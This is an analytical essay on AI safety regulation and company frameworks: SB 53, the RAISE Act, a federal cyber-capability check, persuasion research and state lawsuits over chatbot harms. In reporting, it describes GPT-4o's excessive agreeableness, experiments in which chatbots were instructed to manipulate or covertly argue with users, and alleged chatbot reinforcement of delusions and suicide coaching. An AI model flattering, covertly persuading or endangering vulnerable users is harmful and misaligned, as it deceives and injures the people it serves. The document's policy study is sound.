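California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, which SB 53 was meant to carry out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records what the bill's authors then gave up to satisfy opponents:

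- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- coverage of companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million;
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, which they cut to $1 million;
- protection for contractors who report wrongdoing.

The committee described an earlier version that set the threshold at 100 deaths, which means lawmakers later made the definition stricter even as they weakened enforcement.

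Industry was divided over the bill. Anthropic supported it, as did trade unions, civil society groups and AI safety organisations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations wanted amendments. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law would require relatively little more of it and would oblige its competitors to publish frameworks too.

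The concessions mostly concern penalties, audits and who has to comply. The bill was about catastrophes from the beginning, so lawmakers had no provisions on jobs or discrimination to trade away. Lobbying explains much of the law's weakness, but probably not its focus on catastrophes.

Legislators knew about the wider harms when they passed a law mostly about the dangers with less evidence behind them. The committee had summarised the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that Bengio also led, which covers labour market disruption and concentrated markets as well as weapons and loss of control. The committee called the possible consequences for labour displacement, inequality, democracy and human rights "profound". It also noted that bias and displaced workers were among the effects already visible, while scientists were still debating loss of control.

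Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology will advise every year from 2027 on updating the definitions of frontier models (roughly, the most advanced ones) and of the developers who make them. Nobody has a similar duty to reconsider what counts as a catastrophic risk. The law gives workers' organisations three of the 14 seats on a new consortium, but the consortium's job is to plan a public computing centre.

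### New York adopts the same text

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025. It would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, giving the state grounds to block a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the whole original article and replaced it with a new one (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

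The replacement follows California closely and has no such ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that it also drops the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

New York kept some useful differences from California's law. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can demand further reports. But New York's lawmakers did not add any dangers to those California's law covers. The identical definitions make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, and they also mean that California's choice of which dangers to cover now governs two large markets.

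### What the laws can make a company do

Neither American law sets a required level of safety for a company's models. Each company sets its own thresholds and explains how it applies them, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules or making misleading statements about them. This is an advance on voluntary promises, but it also gives companies an incentive to be vague, because precise promises give the state more to enforce.

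The penalties are small as well. For the smallest company with a duty to publish a framework,

maximum penalty ÷ annual revenue = $1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 per cent

for each violation in California. And the state first has to discover the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

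On paper, the European code demands more than the American states do. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error, and it normally needs independent evaluators to test the model. If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards or keep the model off the market. The company still chooses the criteria, and it does not have to show that anyone needs the model. So in Europe too, a company may go ahead if it controls the hazard, though in the American states even that condition depends on what the company has written in its own framework.

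### A federal check on hacking

The US government made a very different arrangement in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order lets companies voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and it states that it creates no mandatory licence.

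A model falls under this arrangement if it reaches a threshold in classified tests of its "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether it qualifies after consulting cyber and defence officials. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify under the order. The tests do not cover discrimination, employment or political manipulation.

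Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. It restored them on 1 July. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, which, according to Anthropic, cited "national security authorities".

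On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group at the government's request. Officials approved a broad launch in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that after the action against Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as voluntary. The center, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that the government may have had legitimate reasons to act on Mythos.

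The federal government therefore stopped a released model, which the state laws don't provide for. Anthropic's current framework has no separate threshold for the danger that prompted this, so officials were not simply applying the company's list. But they had first learned how serious the danger was from Anthropic's announcement. Companies know the most about their unreleased models, and a government that depends on them for warnings will tend to hear about the hazards they test for.

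It is unclear whether officials now look at anything besides hacking and related threats. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the arrangement as covering advanced cyber capabilities and "other national-security concerns". The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of models among the things outsiders did not know. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release the document. Company frameworks also have narrow lists, but anyone can read them and object to what is missing.

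### A private agenda or a division of labour?

SB 53 contains the best evidence that lawmakers copied a private agenda. They wrote in it that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, and that the problem was inconsistent reporting. They then made the frameworks compulsory and required them to cover topics the leading companies had already written about, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, security and outside testing.

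Specialists outside the companies also shaped this agenda. Bengio helped lead the European drafting and led the review that California's committee relied on. METR's team had proposed frameworks with capability triggers before any company adopted one, and AI safety groups sponsored or supported SB 53. A fairly small community of specialists advised both companies and governments, so the two could have produced similar lists even if no legislator copied a company. This explanation is closer than corporate capture to the criticism of Asilomar, which was that experts set the terms. It doesn't fully explain California's law, though, because the experts' own review included the risks that legislators left out.

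Lawmakers may instead have taken the part that was ready for rules and dealt with the rest elsewhere. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, which makes the RAISE Act the exception. ZwillGen (2025) likewise places SB 53 alongside state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. In Europe, the same AI Act has separate rules for software used in hiring and lending, and the code's drafters presented their chapter as a complement to other EU law. A legislature that passes several statutes on different harms is limiting the scope of each one.

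The claim about readiness is less convincing. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it assesses a danger but does not set a standard the company must meet. Legislators could have asked for a similar description of effects on employment without waiting for a better test. They may have feared another veto, which is a more plausible defence of the short list than any technical obstacle.

Dividing the work among statutes also fails when no statute covers a question, as happened with seed ownership under the 1986 framework for American biotechnology. Discrimination laws protect people from unfair treatment by a particular employer or lender, but they do not make anyone responsible for deciding how much work a society should hand to machines or how much power a few developers should hold.

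So far SB 53 leaves others free to decide those questions. It stops Californian cities from making their own rules about how developers manage catastrophic risk, so they can't impose anything like Cambridge's 1977 ban on the most dangerous DNA experiments, but they can still act on other harms. If Congress adopted California's definition and also barred states from regulating AI in other ways, a law that explicitly covers only a few extreme dangers would also limit what others could decide about the rest.

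## 2025–2026: What happens to AI harms outside the frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its safety framework tracks. That month it also acknowledged that GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, had become too eager to agree with users. No leading company's framework had a threshold for that fault. By the end of 2026, researchers had measured how well chatbots persuade people, and nine American states had sued OpenAI over harm to its users.

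### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could not have released a highly persuasive model without safeguards that lowered the risk. OpenAI said it dropped the persuasion category because persuasion did not meet its new criteria and because many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It planned to rely instead on its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supported state bills on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

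OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed, but its wording suggests it was severity. Someone could win an election by manipulating voters without causing the mass casualties or huge financial losses that OpenAI counts as severe, so its definition excludes the political damage that had put persuasion on the list. OpenAI did not argue that its models were unpersuasive or that testers couldn't measure the danger.

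Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company had not even kept persuasion as a research category. The objection is strong because keeping it in that category would only have committed OpenAI to improving its tests and publishing summaries where feasible.

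That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. As with its other main thresholds, Google DeepMind would then need a safety case before releasing the model widely. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff tests that year showed that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models, and it did not trigger the framework's early warning.

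*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on which the company bases such tests. In some conditions, researchers told models to manipulate people's choices about investments or dietary supplements. The models were least successful at manipulating people on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. A company would therefore need separate tests for investments and elections, but it can run them before releasing a model.

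Google's researchers also narrowed which harms count. They recognise that manipulation can harm people's ability to decide for themselves, but under the framework they count only its later consequences, such as financial loss or damage to democracy. If a chatbot tricked a million people into harmless choices, they would not count the trickery as a harm.

The European code names harmful manipulation among its four main dangers, which led OpenAI to address the subject again. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets the code and California's law. The framework sets tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It promises to hold back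 any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but without a tier or an estimate of the risk, it is hard to see how a model could fail that standard because of manipulation.

### Debating champions against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The expert debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

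| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models' advantage came largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at noticing which persuaders had made things up.

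In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while the AI model increased them by 21 pence. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

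### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Participants in such experiments agree to have a political conversation with a chatbot, which few people do in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore built their own chatbot and paid people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

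The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's screen. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered it. To estimate the effect on people who did hear the chatbot's argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the 51-point increase in the share of people who heard it:

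0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity explains part of the difference. The covert mentions were also short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. A chatbot that argued harder might persuade more people, but more of them would notice. Users already rated this restrained version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

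### Was OpenAI right?

OpenAI could use these experiments to make a better argument than the one it made in 2025. A model's effect on public opinion depends heavily on how often people discuss politics with it at length, which testers cannot learn from the model before its release. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. If OpenAI had kept its old threshold and blocked a model for beating champion debaters, it might well have overreacted.

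But OpenAI's monitoring does not cover the danger that Velez and colleagues tested, in which a company secretly changes its own chatbot's instructions. OpenAI's investigators look for outsiders who misuse its products, and they are badly placed to investigate their employer. Open persuasion is also a problem. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and a campaign could use a model from a company with laxer rules to answer the replies.

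Small effects can also matter. If a chatbot used by 30 million voters moved opinion by 1 point, 300,000 of them would change sides. The experiment can't show that this would happen, because its margin of error on that question includes zero, and Velez and colleagues expect weaker effects in a prominent election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

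On balance, OpenAI's decision to drop the release threshold looks defensible, although the best evidence for it appeared 19 months later. Its decision not to keep persuasion even as a research category looks worse. The company said it would keep studying persuasion, but it gave up a published commitment to do so while the important questions were still open.

### Nine states go to court

State officials used consumer protection law to address harm to young and vulnerable users. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked more than a dozen technology companies for stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter people or feed their delusions. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky then sued the maker of Character.AI, a service with customisable chatbots, for allegedly leading children to harm themselves.

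Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's attorney general accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The state wants penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. That month a coalition led by New York and California was also investigating the company's treatment of children, older people and other vulnerable users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*.

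On 14 October eight more states sued, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they also accuse it of coaching people to commit suicide. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They have not yet proved these allegations in court.

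OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for all AI companies. It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take a break and stricter model behaviour for younger users. In August, two months after Florida's suit, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger limits. Legal pressure may have sped up the launch, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) had noted in May that some companies were already changing their practices in case of an investigation.

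### Could a framework have acted sooner?

OpenAI knew about part of the problem more than a year before Florida sued. According to PPC Land, the state's complaint cites the company's own April 2025 statement about GPT-4o. A framework could have required OpenAI to test how each new model responds to a suicidal or deluded person over several hours of conversation, and to delay the release if it responded badly.

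Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes psychological harm to vulnerable groups among the dangers for which existing frameworks have no explicit trigger. One might suppose that such harm is too small for a document about catastrophes, because it happens to one person at a time. But suppose that a fault gravely injured one user in 100,000 of a chatbot with 500 million users:

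500,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 5,000 people

That would meet OpenAI's own standard of thousands of grave injuries, which don't have to happen in a single incident. Showing that the chatbot caused the injuries would be hard, since some of these people would have been in danger anyway. This is a reason to collect better evidence, and a company with records of the conversations is best placed to collect it.

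Unlike a framework, a court can make a company hand over documents, pay for damage and adopt safeguards it does not want. But courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, and they answer only the questions that the law lets people bring. Opponents of the first field releases of genetically altered bacteria had to argue about environmental studies. The states now have to argue that OpenAI deceived its customers or sold a defective product, and a judge could accept every allegation without considering whether children should have AI companions at all.

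So the courts are belatedly doing part of what an earlier test might have done. An ordinary product safety rule requiring that test would have worked as well as a framework written for catastrophes, provided that somebody had the power to delay the release.

### What else can stop a release?

AI companies say they deal with less extreme harms through other policies and research. These channels differ in how much they can do before a model reaches the public.

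| Channel | What the company does | Can it delay or stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies | Forbids certain uses, such as political campaigning with OpenAI's products | No, though the company can act against a customer afterwards |
| Model Spec or constitution | Describes how models should behave and trains them accordingly | Only if leaders decide that bad behaviour in tests is a reason to wait |
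| Misuse investigations | Looks for influence operations and other abuse | Not the first release, though findings can lead to later restrictions |
| Research on social and economic effects | Studies matters such as emotional well-being, bias and work | Not by itself, since the frameworks set no result that would require a delay |

Anthropic's constitution is its equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec. Such documents probably have the most influence of the four because they shape a model before anyone uses it. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that bad behaviour can stop a release even when it does not clearly fit a tracked category. But if OpenAI had released the model anyway, outsiders would have struggled to show that the release broke a rule.

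Google DeepMind likewise says its other safety practices may lead it to take stricter precautions than its framework requires. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. That criticism applies at least as much to practices without published thresholds.

The research is still worth having. Anthropic's count of political conversations helped Velez and colleagues judge how much their experiment mattered, and no outsider could have produced it. A company could make such research more influential without letting its findings block a release, for example by requiring whoever approves the release to respond to them in writing.

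### The case for a short list

Mengesha criticises the frameworks but credits them with clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. A company that promised to "consider the effects on society" could claim to have kept its promise whatever it did. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so precise rules matter more than they did when the documents were voluntary.

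OpenAI also argues that a high bar ensures the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size. A long list could weaken the rules for everything on it. Suppose that each test wrongly blocks a harmless model 5 per cent of the time, and that the errors are independent:

3 tests: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent of harmless models blocked

20 tests: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

A company that had to delay most of its harmless products would soon loosen its tests, including the one for pathogens. This is a good argument against giving every social harm its own threshold. It is a weaker argument against adding one or two thresholds for well-documented harms, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, and it doesn't apply to publishing research on the other harms.

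Companies can argue that they lack the authority to make decisions about job losses, and the same argument applies to elections. Many of the people who now complain about what the frameworks omit would be alarmed if an executive blocked a model for political reasons. But a company needs no mandate from voters to protect a suicidal customer from its own product, because manufacturers already have that kind of responsibility.

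### Who pays for everything else?

Mengesha, whose paper appeared at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), criticizes companies more broadly for putting most of their effort into preventing disasters and very little into preparing for the ones they fail to prevent. If prevention works 99 times in 100, AI companies, hospitals, power companies and governments still have to deal with the remaining case, and they may be discussing how to do so for the first time.

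The reason is partly economic. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on emergency planning that would save society $100 million, of which the company itself would save $5 million. Society would gain $90 million overall, but the company would lose $5 million, so it has no financial reason to pay. Each company would also like the others to go first. Mengesha adds that companies benefit from staying vague about what they would do in a crisis, because a detailed plan would limit their freedom and weaken their position with regulators.

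Mengesha proposes a public register of response plans. A government body would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials could then look for gaps before an emergency. They might reward good plans with contracts or access to public computing power, and companies might post bonds they would lose if they failed to act. The register would suit a stolen model or a spreading cyberattack better than a slow change in how teenagers make friends, because a slow change has no obvious point at which to start a plan.

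This is good evidence that the frameworks neglect resilience, but not that prevention crowds it out. A company that spent less on testing for pathogens might not spend the savings on emergency planning, and Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves priority. A better criticism is that companies sometimes rely on resilience that nobody has agreed to provide. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for a highly manipulative model, partly because it expects "social defenses" against large-scale misuse. Schools, newspapers and election officials might supply those defences, but the framework includes no funding for them and no check that they exist.

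In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge governments and other institutions to reform. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. The persuasion experiments fit this view, since models that could beat champion debaters had little influence when people used a chatbot for ordinary tasks.

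If that view is right, institutions have some time to adapt, and a short company framework is less worrying because other people can deal with what it leaves out. But the pace is not slow everywhere. Teenagers started confiding in chatbots before most schools or legislatures had responded. A general call for reform also leaves open which institution should act first and who should pay.

Monitoring persuasion would be an easy place to start. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send chatbots the same political questions at regular intervals and look for unexplained changes in the answers. The auditors would not need access to a company's secrets or have to decide which political views are correct. But the Californian and New York laws on catastrophic risk do not cover persuasion, so neither makes anyone responsible for these audits.
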